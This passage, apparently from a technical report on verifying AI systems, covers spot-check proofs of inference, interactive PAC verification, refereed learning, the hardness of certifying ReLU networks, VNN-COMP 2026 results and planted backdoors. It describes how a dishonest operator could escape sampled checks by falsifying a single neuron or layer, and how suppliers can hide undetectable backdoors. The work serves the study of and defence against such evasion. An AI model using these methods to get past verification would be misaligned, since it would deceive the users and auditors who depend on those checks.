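Checking only parts of the computation takes much less work. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) do this with two commitments in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The first fixes the correct weights and is public before the test. The server makes the second after each run to fix the *trace*, which is the set of values that all the neurons took.

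The verifier picks a random output neuron and asks for its value, its incoming weights, and the values of all neurons that feed into it. It recomputes the neuron's value, then moves to one of those neurons at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Anchuri and colleagues first considered testing neurons at random throughout the network. In their experiments, the traces of two different models often disagreed only in late layers, which means many of these tests would find nothing. The verifier's path instead starts at the disputed output and ends at an input that the server cannot change.

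The server only has to hash the trace and reveal a few entries, which reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments with ResNet-18 image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the test always caught a server that ran a model with very different behaviour. It also caught several attempts to forge a trace, including one that used gradient descent to search for values that fit the correct weights.

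The guarantee is much weaker than that of a full proof. Anchuri and colleagues prove *other-model soundness*, which covers a server that runs some other model and reports its trace honestly. The proof assumes that models with different outputs also have clearly different traces and that the test can tell such traces apart. The evidence for both assumptions is experimental. Security against arbitrary cheating by a language model's operator remains open. For example, a server could set one value in a layer of 4,096 neurons to an enormous number and compute everything after it correctly. This can change the output completely, but if the test picks the neurons on its path uniformly at random, it has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of checking the false value. A provider that routinely substitutes a smaller model to save money is more likely to be caught, because a moderate chance of detection on each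 query adds up over many queries.

If two servers run the same model and at least one is honest, a dispute between them can replace the proof. Anchuri and colleagues give a protocol that finds the servers' first disagreement in a number of rounds logarithmic in the size of the model, using the same kind of halving as doubly-efficient debate.

A verifier can also sample single layers and check a full proof of each. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tests this on models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B, although the result for the largest model comes from one run. The chance of detection again depends on how many layers the server falsifies. If it falsifies one layer out of 80, a verifier that samples eight has a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and would need to sample 76 for a 95 per cent chance.

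*TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the network's internal values that takes up only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its experiments, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the verifier still needs access to the weights, because it has to recompute the values with the model.

### A valid proof of a wrong answer

All these methods for networks support only the execution claim. Suppose a small network is meant to compute the majority of three bits but has a fault and outputs 0 on (1, 1, 0). A proof of inference will confirm that the network outputs 0. A checker with the secret value M(5, 7, 11) = 3 will reject 0 as the majority of those bits with a probability of at least 97 per cent. The digest depends on the network, faulty or not, while the secret value depends on the function the network was meant to compute.

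A proof of inference still matters for correctness because it can connect an answer to earlier tests of the model. A provider might show auditors an unbiased model and then serve a biased one to its users, a practice known as *fairwashing*. If the auditors publish the digest of the model they tested, the provider cannot switch models without failing the proof. If the model has passed a list of secret tests, each proof shows a user that the answer came from the tested model. But somebody who knows an input on which the model fails can still submit it, and the wrong answer will come with a valid proof.

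## Verifying a trained model with less data than training needs

A proof of inference shows that a particular network produced an answer, and a similar proof can show that a trainer ran the agreed training program. But a correctly trained model can still be poor if the training data were skewed or the program stopped at a bad local minimum. Someone who pays for a model also wants to know whether the trainer could have delivered a much better one.

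### Why the model's own error is the easy part

Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. Let D be the distribution of the bank's applicants and their outcomes, and let L(h) be the probability that a model h is wrong about an applicant drawn at random from D. Let L(H) be the lowest error of any model in a class H. The trainer delivers h and claims that L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, meaning that no model in H beats h by more than ε.

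The bank can measure L(h) itself with secret tests. About 18,400 random applicants with known outcomes are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose the estimate is 15 per cent. The trainer has done well if the best model in H errs on 14 per cent of applicants, but badly if it errs on 2 per cent. The bank can't tell which is the case by testing h, because L(H) depends on every model in the class, including those nobody has tried.

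If the bank knows that H contains a perfect model, L(H) is zero and the bank can check the claim by measuring L(h). Otherwise, the obvious way to estimate L(H) takes as many samples as training does, on the order of d/ε². Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that the models in H can label in every possible way.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked whether an untrusted prover can reduce this cost. They call the task *PAC verification*, after "probably approximately correct", the standard model of learning from random examples. A class H is α-PAC verifiable if some verifier and some honest prover, both efficient in time and samples, meet two conditions for every distribution D and all positive ε and δ:

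- With the honest prover, the verifier outputs a model h with L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- With any other prover, however powerful, the verifier outputs a model that violates this bound with probability at most δ. It may reject instead.

The trainer's claim to the bank has α = 1. The verifier's random samples act as advice because they depend on the task and not on the model, and the advice is secret because the prover must not see the samples in advance.

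The guarantee is relative to H, so a bad model can pass if the whole class is bad. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) instead gives protocols that verify whatever evaluation result the prover claims, even one far from the best in the class. The guarantee also bounds only the average error over D. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that developers could use such proofs to show, before activating an AI system, that it is aligned with human values that nobody has written down formally. But a bound on average error would not rule out a rare catastrophe.

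### Proving that no threshold does well

Some models predict that applicants will repay if their income reaches a certain threshold. Suppose 10 per cent of applicants earn less than 20,000 and repaid, and another 10 per cent earn at least 40,000 and defaulted. A threshold of 20,000 or more is wrong about everyone in the first group, and a lower threshold is wrong about everyone in the second, so every threshold has an error of at least 10 per cent. Goldwasser and colleagues call the two incomes and the claimed percentage a *certificate of loss*. The verifier checks it by counting both groups in a random sample.

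A certificate like this always exists for a bound of half the true L(H), but may not exist for any higher bound. If the best threshold misclassifies 10 per cent of all applicants on each side, its error is 20 per cent, but no two incomes give a bound above 10 per cent. The protocol therefore has α = 2.

A single threshold takes so few samples to learn that the certificate saves none. If the bank has d branches and a model sets a separate threshold for each, the VC dimension is d and learning takes on the order of d/ε² samples. The certificate lists two groups for each branch and the share of applicants in each group. Estimating these shares one by one would again take about d samples.

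But the verifier only has to check a list it already has, and it can detect errors with far fewer samples by counting pairs that fall in the same group. Suppose the prover claims there are 20,000 groups of equal size, but half of them are empty and the others are twice as large as claimed. Among 1,000 random applicants, we expect about 25 pairs from the same group if the claim is true and about 50 if it is false. In general, on the order of √d samples are enough to tell a correct list from one that is far off.

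This saving requires the prover's help. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that estimating L(H) without a prover takes at least on the order of d/log d samples. They construct data in which every branch has high-income applicants who defaulted, but only some branches also have low-income applicants who repaid. A threshold can classify either kind correctly on its own, but must misclassify one kind in any branch that has both. L(H) can therefore be used to calculate how many branches have both, and estimating how many different values a distribution takes is known to need that many samples.

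The honest prover needs far more samples than an ordinary trainer, on the order of d³, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε, because the verifier's test reliably accepts only a very accurate list. The verifier needs √d·log d/ε⁶ samples. For ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, this is less than the d/ε² needed for training only when d is in the tens of billions. In later protocols for a similar class, functions that output 1 on k intervals and 0 elsewhere, the verifier needs far fewer samples. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reports that Mutreja and Shafer's 2023 protocol needs √k/ε^2.5 samples, and gives a protocol that needs √k/ε², which is optimal.

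Despite its name, a certificate of loss does not depend on the delivered model. The bank could use the same certificate to judge models from other trainers, so in this report's terms it is untrusted advice. The verifier runs each model on the samples the verifier holds and never reads the model's internals.

### Delegating queries that the verifier cannot make

The prover may also have a better kind of access to the data than the verifier. Let f be an unknown yes/no function on n bits, with all inputs equally likely. The verifier receives random inputs with f's value on each, while the prover can ask for f's value on any input it chooses.

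The *parity* of a set T of input positions is the linear function that adds up the bits in those positions. The *Fourier coefficient* of f for T measures how well this parity predicts f. A coefficient of 0.1 means f and the parity agree on 55 per cent of inputs. A few large coefficients nearly determine many natural functions, including small decision trees. Random examples are enough to estimate any one coefficient, but there are 2^n coefficients, and most theorists believe finding the large ones from random examples alone is infeasible. An algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 finds them quickly using queries.

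The verifier could ask the prover for a list of the large coefficients. It could estimate each one and discard false entries, but it would not notice if the prover left some out. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore have the verifier run the search itself and ask the prover only for values of f. Each round works as follows:

1. The verifier takes m fresh random examples, picks a secret position i\*, and flips that bit in every example.
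2. It considers all the strings it can form by adding flipped examples modulo 2, and sends the prover a random basis for this set, a short list of strings whose sums produce all the others.
3. For every string in the set and every position i, the prover returns the value of f on that string with bit i flipped.
4. The verifier's own examples are among these inputs, because flipping bit i\* again restores them. The verifier rejects if the prover's answer for any of them is wrong.

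The prover can't tell which answers the verifier already knows. Suppose the verifier looks for coefficients of size at least τ, and the prover lies about more than τ/4 of the values for some position. In each round, the verifier picks that position with probability 1/n and then catches a lie with probability at least τ/4. Over thousands of rounds, the verifier will almost certainly catch a prover that keeps lying this much.

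To find a set T with a large positive coefficient, the verifier guesses the parity of T on each basis string, which determines the parity on all the other strings generated from the basis. Flipping bit i changes the parity exactly when i is in T. The verifier compares f on the flipped strings with the guessed parity on the original ones, and concludes that i is in T if the two differ on most strings. A large negative coefficient works the same way with the answers reversed. Since m grows only with the logarithm of n/τ⁴, the verifier can try all 2^m combinations of guesses.

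For n = 100, τ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the protocol uses 26 random examples in each of about 26,600 rounds, for a total of about 690,000. The honest prover must make more than 100 trillion queries. The number of queries grows only polynomially with n, but this is far too many for a function whose values come from experiments or human labels.

Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, made the verifier's sample count independent of n. Their verifier needs a number of examples polynomial in t/ε to find the t largest coefficients up to an error of ε, and only a constant number to find the single largest up to a constant error. They first designed a protocol in which the verifier makes few queries, then showed how to replace those queries with random examples and the prover's answers.

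Gur and colleagues also treat *k-juntas*, functions that depend on only k of the n bits. Their verifier needs on the order of 2^k examples, whatever n is. Without a prover, the number must grow with n, because each label provides at most one bit of information about which positions matter. Nobody knows how to learn constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates from random examples, even when one of these circuits computes f exactly. With a prover, Gur and colleagues need slightly more than polynomially many random examples, but the error may exceed the best possible by a factor polynomial in log n.

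In the Fourier protocol, the verifier builds h itself from the coefficients, so it has no model to inspect, and there is no certificate. The verifier relies on keeping its examples secret, because a prover who knew them could answer truthfully on those inputs and lie about the rest.

### Limits on the savings

For some classes, a prover does not substantially reduce the number of samples needed. Goldwasser and colleagues take a set X of about d² inputs and a random collection of functions that each output 1 on exactly half of X. Learning this class takes about d samples, up to logarithmic factors. They prove that a verifier required to output a function from the class also needs at least on the order of d samples, whatever access the prover has.

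To see why, suppose every label is 1. If the inputs are uniform on X, every function in the class is wrong half the time, so all are equally good. But if the inputs come only from the half of X on which some function g outputs 1, g is always right, while every other function in the class is wrong at least a quarter of the time. With far fewer than d samples, the verifier will probably see no input twice, and the two cases look almost the same. A dishonest prover can therefore act as if the inputs were uniform and offer a function other than g.

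Mutreja and Shafer proved a lower bound of √d/ε² samples for PAC verification over arbitrary distributions, where d is the VC dimension. A prover can therefore reduce the dependence on d from linear to about √d at best, as it does for intervals. Their bound allows the same input to appear with different labels. Gur and colleagues show that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of Boolean functions if a fixed function gives the labels and the honest prover has unlimited time. They conclude that this model of verification becomes trivial unless the honest prover has to be efficient.

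Bun and colleagues explain the square root by relating verification to *identity testing*, which asks whether samples come from a claimed distribution. In their protocol, the prover sends a complete description D′ of the data and a model that is best for D′. The verifier uses its samples to test whether any model in H has a clearly different error on D′ than on the real distribution. If none does, the verifier can use D′ to check whether the delivered model is close to the best without more data. D′ is again untrusted advice, since it depends on the task and not on the model. Bun and colleagues count only the verifier's samples and do not try to limit message length or computing time.

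Conversely, a verifier can be used to test whether labels are random if its protocol is sound for every distribution, even if the honest prover relies on a known distribution of inputs. The tester runs the verifier with a simulated prover that assumes the labels are coin flips. If they are, the verifier accepts a model with an error near 1/2. If some model in H predicts the labels clearly better than chance, the verifier must either reject or output a model whose error is clearly below 1/2. The verifier therefore needs at least enough samples to distinguish these cases. If models in H can fit random labels on m typical inputs clearly better than chance, this takes on the order of √m samples, again because fewer samples will probably contain no repeated input.

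The same connection gives a protocol for functions that output 1 on k separate rectangles in n dimensions, with a sample count of k^(6/7)·log^n k times a factor that depends on n and ε. The saving matters only for enormous k. With a million rectangles in the plane, the exponent 6/7 reduces the sample count by a factor of about 7, but the squared logarithm increases it by a factor of about 190.

### One certificate for every user

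The Fourier protocol requires the trainer to answer new questions from every client. In Ngo and Kim's *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026), the trainer publishes a model h and a certificate π once, and any user can check them against their own data. If the check succeeds, h is valid for that user's distribution, even if the trainer used different data. This property, which they call *universal soundness*, follows from ordinary soundness because an honest trainer with the wrong data is one of the provers that the verifier must guard against.

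The method applies to *statistical query* algorithms, which use only averages, such as the current model's error rate or the slope of the error in some direction, rather than individual examples. They tolerate an error of τ in each average. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can take this form. Estimating the averages reliably takes many samples because each query may depend on earlier answers, and so may pick up a chance pattern in the sample. The best methods need √k/τ² samples for k such queries, up to logarithmic factors.

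If all k queries are fixed before anyone draws the sample, the union bound reduces this to log k/τ². Estimating one average to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 samples, and estimating a million averages together takes only about 88,000. Ngo and Kim use this difference in a simple protocol:

1. The trainer runs the algorithm and records every query and answer. This record is the certificate.
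2. The user reruns the algorithm, taking the answers from the record, and checks that it asks the same queries and ends with h.
3. The user estimates all the recorded averages on their own sample and rejects if any is too far from the recorded answer.

If the record passes, it is a possible run of the algorithm on the user's distribution, so h has the quality the algorithm guarantees. The record is a certificate in the strict sense because it depends on the training run that produced h. The user's sample acts as secret advice, and it must be independent of the record, because a trainer who knew the sample could invent answers that fit it. Unlike the bank with its thresholds, the user has to read the model, because step 2 compares the recomputed h with the published one.

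For deterministic algorithms, the protocol needs no further setup and is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. Randomised algorithms need further setup because a trainer could try many random seeds and publish the one that suits it. Ngo and Kim derive the random bits from a public hash function and prove soundness in the *random oracle model*, which treats the hash function as truly random, but only against provers with limited computing power. The algorithm must also work even if whoever answers its queries knows its random bits, and it may draw fresh random bits only a constant number of times. This allows a random starting point followed by deterministic steps, but not ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which makes new random choices at every step.

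The user saves data but no computing time. If someone trained a network with a billion weights for 100,000 steps in this way, with one query per weight at each step, the record would contain 10^14 answers. At 7 bits each, that is nearly 90 terabytes, and the user would have to repeat every update and estimate every average. The quality guarantee would also be weak. The certificate would show only that training on the user's own distribution could have produced this model, and no general theorem shows that gradient descent finds a nearly optimal network.

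Ngo and Kim prove a lower bound on the work required by a broad range of statistical query protocols. The user can always check k queries with about log k samples. By Mutreja and Shafer's bound, verifying a class of VC dimension d takes at least about √d samples, so log k must be at least on the order of √d, which makes k at least exponential in √d. Mutreja and Shafer independently obtained a similar way to delegate adaptive queries interactively.

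Completeness is guaranteed only if the trainer's and the user's data come from the same distribution. A user with somewhat different data may therefore reject a model that would have worked well for them.

### Two provers and a single experiment

Sometimes even a few thousand labels are too many. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, give the example of two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may require a laboratory to make and purify the proteins and image them with an electron microscope. A referee tries to choose the better model with help from two provers, at least one of which is honest. The referee can run the models but does not see inside them, and it compares only these two instead of a whole class of models.

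If an additive error of η is acceptable, the referee draws on the order of 1/η² random inputs and asks both provers for the true answers and the models' predictions. If the provers disagree anywhere, the referee checks one disputed value itself, which exposes the liar. It then uses the other prover's answers for everything else, so it needs at most one experiment in total.

This fails if both models are very accurate. If one errs on one input in a trillion and the other on two, a random sample will almost certainly contain no error by either. Canetti and colleagues therefore sample only inputs on which the models disagree, since all others contribute equally to both error rates. The difficulty is finding inputs on which they disagree without letting a dishonest prover choose them.

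They solve it by counting, using the same kind of halving as doubly-efficient debate. Suppose the first prover claims that the models disagree on 1,000 of the 2^100 possible inputs, of which 400 start with 0 and 600 start with 1. If the total is false, at least one of the two parts is also false, and the second prover points to it. After 100 rounds, one input is left, and the referee runs both models on it. The provers then swap roles. To draw a random disagreement, the referee picks a random number, say 617, and asks for the 617th input in dictionary order on which the models disagree. The referee then uses the counting protocol to confirm that exactly 616 disagreements come before that input.

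About 1 + 1/ε² of these inputs are enough to choose, with high probability, a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times the better model's. As before, the provers supply the true answers, and the referee checks at most one of them itself. With a single prover, the referee would need the true answer on almost every possible input. For losses that count some mistakes as worse than others, the factor of 1 + ε becomes 3 + ε.

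The referee relies on its own experiment and on knowing how likely each input is, without a certificate or anything else prepared in advance. Canetti and colleagues prove that it needs both this knowledge and the freedom to choose which input to test. If it lacks either, it needs at least about 1/η true answers to achieve an additive error of η. For example, if one of the two models is perfect, a dishonest prover can pretend that the other one is, and the referee can't refute this until it sees the true answer on an input where the models differ.

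The assumption that one prover is honest is plausible if the provers compete. Canetti and colleagues report that a commercial application uses an earlier protocol of this kind to delegate computations, with rewards that encourage competing provers to tell the truth.

The provers, however, may need exponential time. If one model is perfect, 1 + ε times its error is still zero, so the referee must choose it even if the other errs on only one of the 2^d inputs. Provers who can only run the models may have to try nearly all inputs to find that error. Reading the code does not help in general. Canetti and colleagues show that any protocol with such a guarantee could be used to decide satisfiability. They give an efficient protocol for the special case where each model depends on only about log d of the input bits and everyone knows which ones.

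## Certifying that a neural network has no failing input

A checker who can only run a model may have to try nearly every input to find a single error, but one who has the weights can also analyse how the network computes its output. The usual aim is to show that no input in some region violates a given property. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image whose pixel values differ from those of a given photograph by at most 1/255, and the property might be that the label stays the same. An input in the region that violates the property is a *failing input*, and the *safety claim* is that the region contains none.

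Anyone can confirm a failing input by running the network on it once. Showing that none exists is much harder, for the same reason that when a circuit decides satisfiability, its "no" answers are harder to check than its "yes" answers. A satisfiability question can be encoded directly in a network's weights.

### A formula inside a network

Most work on this problem concerns networks of *ReLU* units, which compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero. Guy Katz and colleagues introduced an early solver for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017) and stated that finding a failing input is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that the problem is NP-complete even with one hidden layer. Their expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), contains the following construction.

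Each input is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for true. The clause "a or b or c" becomes the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c), with 1 − a in place of a wherever the clause contains "not a". On 0/1 inputs, the unit outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. For each variable x, two more units compute ReLU(1/2 − x) and ReLU(x − 1/2). Their sum is the distance from x to 1/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when x is 0 or 1. The network adds up these distances and subtracts the outputs of the clause units. With n variables, the result is n/2 if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, and smaller otherwise.

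Take the formula whose satisfying assignment the search circuit found earlier:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) and (not x or not z).

The network for it has ten hidden units and computes

|x − 1/2| + |y − 1/2| + |z − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − x − y) − ReLU(x − z) − ReLU(y + z − 1) − ReLU(x + z − 1).

At (0, 1, 0), the only satisfying assignment, the output is 3/2. At (1, 1, 0) the second clause is false and the output is 1/2. At (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) all the clause units output 0, but so do the distances, and the total is 0. The safety claim "the output stays below 3/2" therefore has exactly one failing input. (This formula is easy because its clauses have only two parts. With three parts per clause, satisfiability is NP-complete.)

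The difficulty does not come from telling nearly equal numbers apart, because the output never exceeds n/2 − 1 when the formula is unsatisfiable. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 makes some clause false. If rounding moved that clause's variables by a total of t, the original distances fell short of their maximum by at least t and the clause unit subtracted at least 1 − t, so the output was at least 1 below n/2.

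For the problem to be in NP, every network with a failing input must have a short proof that one exists. Sälzer and Lange point out that *Reluplex* proposed the failing input itself as the proof, without bounding how many digits its real-valued coordinates might need. They instead guess which ReLU units are on. Fixing this makes the network linear, so linear programming can find a failing input that matches the guess, if there is one, in polynomial time. By a standard theorem about linear programs, some such input then has only polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange also found that a component in the original hardness proof, meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1, allowed every number in between.

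Deciding whether a failing input exists is NP-complete, and deciding that none exists is coNP-complete. Both problems stay hard even if every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. They are solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded by a constant, because k units have at most 2^k on/off patterns and one linear program can check each pattern.

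### What advice and certificates could achieve

A one-bit certificate would be enough if it came from a trusted party who had already examined the network. Without such a party, the checker can use only advice, which cannot depend on the network, and certificates that it tests itself.

Suppose a polynomial-time checker could decide every safety claim with one advice string for each network size. The construction above would turn it into a polynomial-time algorithm that solves satisfiability using advice, so NP would lie in P/poly and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse by the Karp–Lipton theorem. If instead every safe network had a short certificate that a polynomial-time checker could verify without advice, coNP would equal NP.

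Using both together requires a weaker assumption, that coNP lies in NP/poly. Chee-Keng Yap proved in 1983 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its third level. The argument starts from a statement with three quantifiers:

for every x there is a y such that for every z, R(x, y, z) accepts.

Once x and y are fixed, the claim about every z belongs to coNP, so it translates into the claim that some network N(x, y) is safe. Suppose a checker V can verify short certificates for such claims with the help of advice a. The statement is then equivalent to a new one:

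there is an a such that V, using a, never accepts a certificate for an unsafe network, and for every x there are a y and a certificate c such that V accepts c for N(x, y).

If the original statement is true, the correct advice makes the new one true. If any string a makes the new statement true, V accepts certificates only for safe networks, so the original statement is also true. The condition that V never accepts a certificate for an unsafe network has the form "for every network, certificate and input", so it doesn't add a level. The statement's form has therefore changed from "for every, there is, for every" to "there is, for every, there is". If every third-level statement can change form in this way, the levels above the third contain nothing new.

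In 2005, Jin-Yi Cai and colleagues lowered the collapse to S2P with an NP oracle, a class in which two provers compete to convince a verifier that can query the oracle. Most theorists consider this collapse improbable too, so some safe networks almost certainly have no short certificates, even for a checker with the best possible advice.

Allowing a constant number of rounds of interaction would not change this. Any such proof can be shortened to an AM proof, and advice can replace Arthur's coin flips, so AM/poly equals NP/poly. Raz's protocol avoids this limit because its advice is secret, but someone would first have to compute the secret value from a table of all safe networks.

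With polynomially many rounds, the verifier needs no advice, because the prover can use the sum-check protocol to show that the number of failing inputs is zero. But as with unsatisfiable formulas, the honest prover in the known protocols must be able to count, even if it already knows that the network is safe. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, the region contains about 10^1466 images.

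| Method that works for every ReLU network | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Polynomial-time check with advice | NP lies in P/poly |
| Short certificates without advice | NP equals coNP |
| Short certificates with advice | coNP lies in NP/poly |
| Constant number of rounds, with advice | coNP lies in NP/poly |
| Polynomially many rounds, without advice | None, because such proofs exist, but the known honest provers must be able to count failing inputs |

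### Networks from practice

One objection is that these theorems concern the worst networks, and nobody trains a network to encode a difficult formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from the latest edition of an annual competition. Thirteen tools attempted 3,373 safety claims in the main track, with a time limit for each claim. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (93.8 per cent), proving 1,982 and finding failing inputs for 1,182.

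| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved by the winner | Failing input found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100–35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
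| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Progress has been fast on some of these. *Reluplex* used the collision-avoidance networks as its case study. Checking a single claim then took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims with a limit of 116 seconds per claim. Four tools also solved all the encoded formulas, which have up to 100 variables and use a construction much like the one above.

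The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner settled every claim about a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of those about transformers a thousand times smaller. Part of the reason is that a ReLU unit makes verification harder only if it is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. In a small region, many units never switch, so they act as linear functions there. The verifier may need to consider separate cases only for the remaining units. A large network can therefore be easy to verify around one photograph but far too hard to verify on the set of all photographs.

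The leading tools exploit this with *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds on each unit's output over the whole region, and if these are too loose to prove the claim, they split the region or a unit's range in two and try again. For example, the network for the contradictory formula "x and not x" computes |x − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(x), and the claim is that this stays below 1/2. For x between 0 and 1, |x − 1/2| is at most 1/2 and each ReLU is at least 0, so the upper bound is exactly 1/2, which is too loose to prove the claim. If the interval is split in the middle, 1 − x is at least 1/2 on the left half and x is at least 1/2 on the right half, so the output is at most 0 on both. Two cases are enough here, but a formula with many variables may need exponentially many.

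The competition's overall percentage also depends on which claims people submitted. Nearly a third came from the sentence classifiers, which have only 30 inputs. Without them, the winner's percentage falls to 90.9. Another benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. When its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 claims about these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 timed out. The competition used 60 claims chosen to include many slow ones, and the winner settled 38. Widening one network raised its accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 per cent, but the share of test images it classified both correctly and with provable robustness fell from 66.0 to 60.3 per cent.

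There is even less evidence for current language models. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. Theoretical results also suggest that verification is harder when inputs can have any length. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange proved in 2024 that no algorithm can decide whether an idealised transformer encoder accepts at least one input. With fixed-width arithmetic the problem becomes decidable, but some versions are as hard as any problem in NEXP. Limiting the input length puts the problem back in NP, because a failing text of limited length is itself a short proof that a failing input exists.

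So the objection is right about many trained networks and small regions, for which programs find short proofs. It fails if someone has a reason to make the network hard to verify. A tool called ReluSplitter already does this for benchmarks by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but more of its units can switch on and off. In the competition, the top two tools solved all 120 claims in the set that contained these networks, while the third-placed tool solved 78 per cent.

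### Proofs that a verifier leaves behind

A user who relies on a tool's verdict that a network is safe has to trust a large, complicated program. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect answer from each of eight tools, including the winner, although some of these answers only lacked a required counterexample. One participant, SobolBox, reports a network as safe if a search of sampled inputs finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

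The competition usually has no way to check whether a claim is true. It penalises a tool for calling a network safe only if another tool produces a valid failing input. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 claims were true and received full marks, whereas the winner could prove only 123. The benchmark's creators had removed claims for which they could easily find a failing input, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have been right every time, but nobody can confirm this from its answers.

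Some verifiers therefore also produce a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the certificate that the verifier Marabou produces, a tree that records how Marabou split the problem into cases. In each final case, linear inequalities describe the network, and the certificate shows that they contradict the existence of a failing input. By the *Farkas lemma*, one can show any such contradiction by multiplying the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up.

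The example with "x and not x" needs one split. On the left half, the network's output is −1/2 − x, which is at least 1/2 only if x ≤ −1. But −x ≤ 0 everywhere in the region, and adding the two inequalities gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. On the right half, the output is x − 3/2, so a failing input would need x ≥ 2, but x ≤ 1 everywhere in the region. The certificate consists of the split and the multipliers for both halves, which are all 1. The checker only has to do this arithmetic and confirm that the cases cover the whole region.

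*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that the result's reliability then depends on the checker instead of the verifier, so the checker should ideally have its own proof of soundness. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that this approach has led to the first certified proof checker for neural networks, whereas proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible.

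These certificates can be very long, because the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of units. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary proof steps. Its best method makes proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cuts checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, while adding 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time. These savings are useful, but the growth remains exponential. If each extra layer of splits doubles the tree, even an 82 per cent reduction makes room for only two or three more layers. The competition does not yet require certificates, and Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

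Such a certificate may also not hold for the deployed network if that network differs from the one that was verified. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results. The competition's organisers found that the software can classify inputs close to the limit differently depending on the order of its calculations. A proof avoids this problem if its margin is larger than the possible rounding error.

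### Flaws that somebody planted

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the supplier of a network can plant some flaws that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the weights. A sound verifier will still never certify a flawed network, because no valid certificate for it exists. But if no efficient algorithm can tell flawed networks from clean ones, a sound and efficient verifier that works without the supplier's help can certify almost none of the clean ones either.

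Advice can contain facts that no efficient algorithm could find. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns files of any length into 256 bits, so some pairs of files must have the same hash. Nobody knows such a pair, but an advice string could contain one. Cryptographers therefore distinguish between security against uniform attackers, which are single programs, and security against *non-uniform* attackers, which also receive a polynomial-length advice string for each input length. Security against non-uniform attackers is the stronger assumption and is common in cryptography.

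This assumption is plausible for schemes that draw a fresh random key after the advice is fixed. A list of a billion 128-bit keys has about one chance in 3·10^29 of containing the right one. Under the assumption, every other string of polynomial length is nearly as useless. A detector with advice is a non-uniform attacker on the scheme that hides the flaw, so if the scheme is secure in this sense, no advice prepared beforehand will help the detector.

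Keeping the advice secret does not help either. If a detector draws its advice at random, its chance of success is the average over all the possible strings, and each string gives almost no advantage, so the average does too. Secrecy mattered for a list of tests because the maker could adapt the model to the list, but here the maker can hide the flaw without knowing the advice. Advice that depends on the planted flaw would expose it at once, for instance by containing a failing input, but only someone who knew the flaw could easily write such advice.

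### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A user may not need to find the flaw in advance. It could be enough to raise an alarm when an input activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible. A *backdoor* in their sense is a change that makes a function give a different answer on a secret input, the *trigger*, and almost nowhere else. They define the problem as a game for a class F of yes/no functions on n bits:

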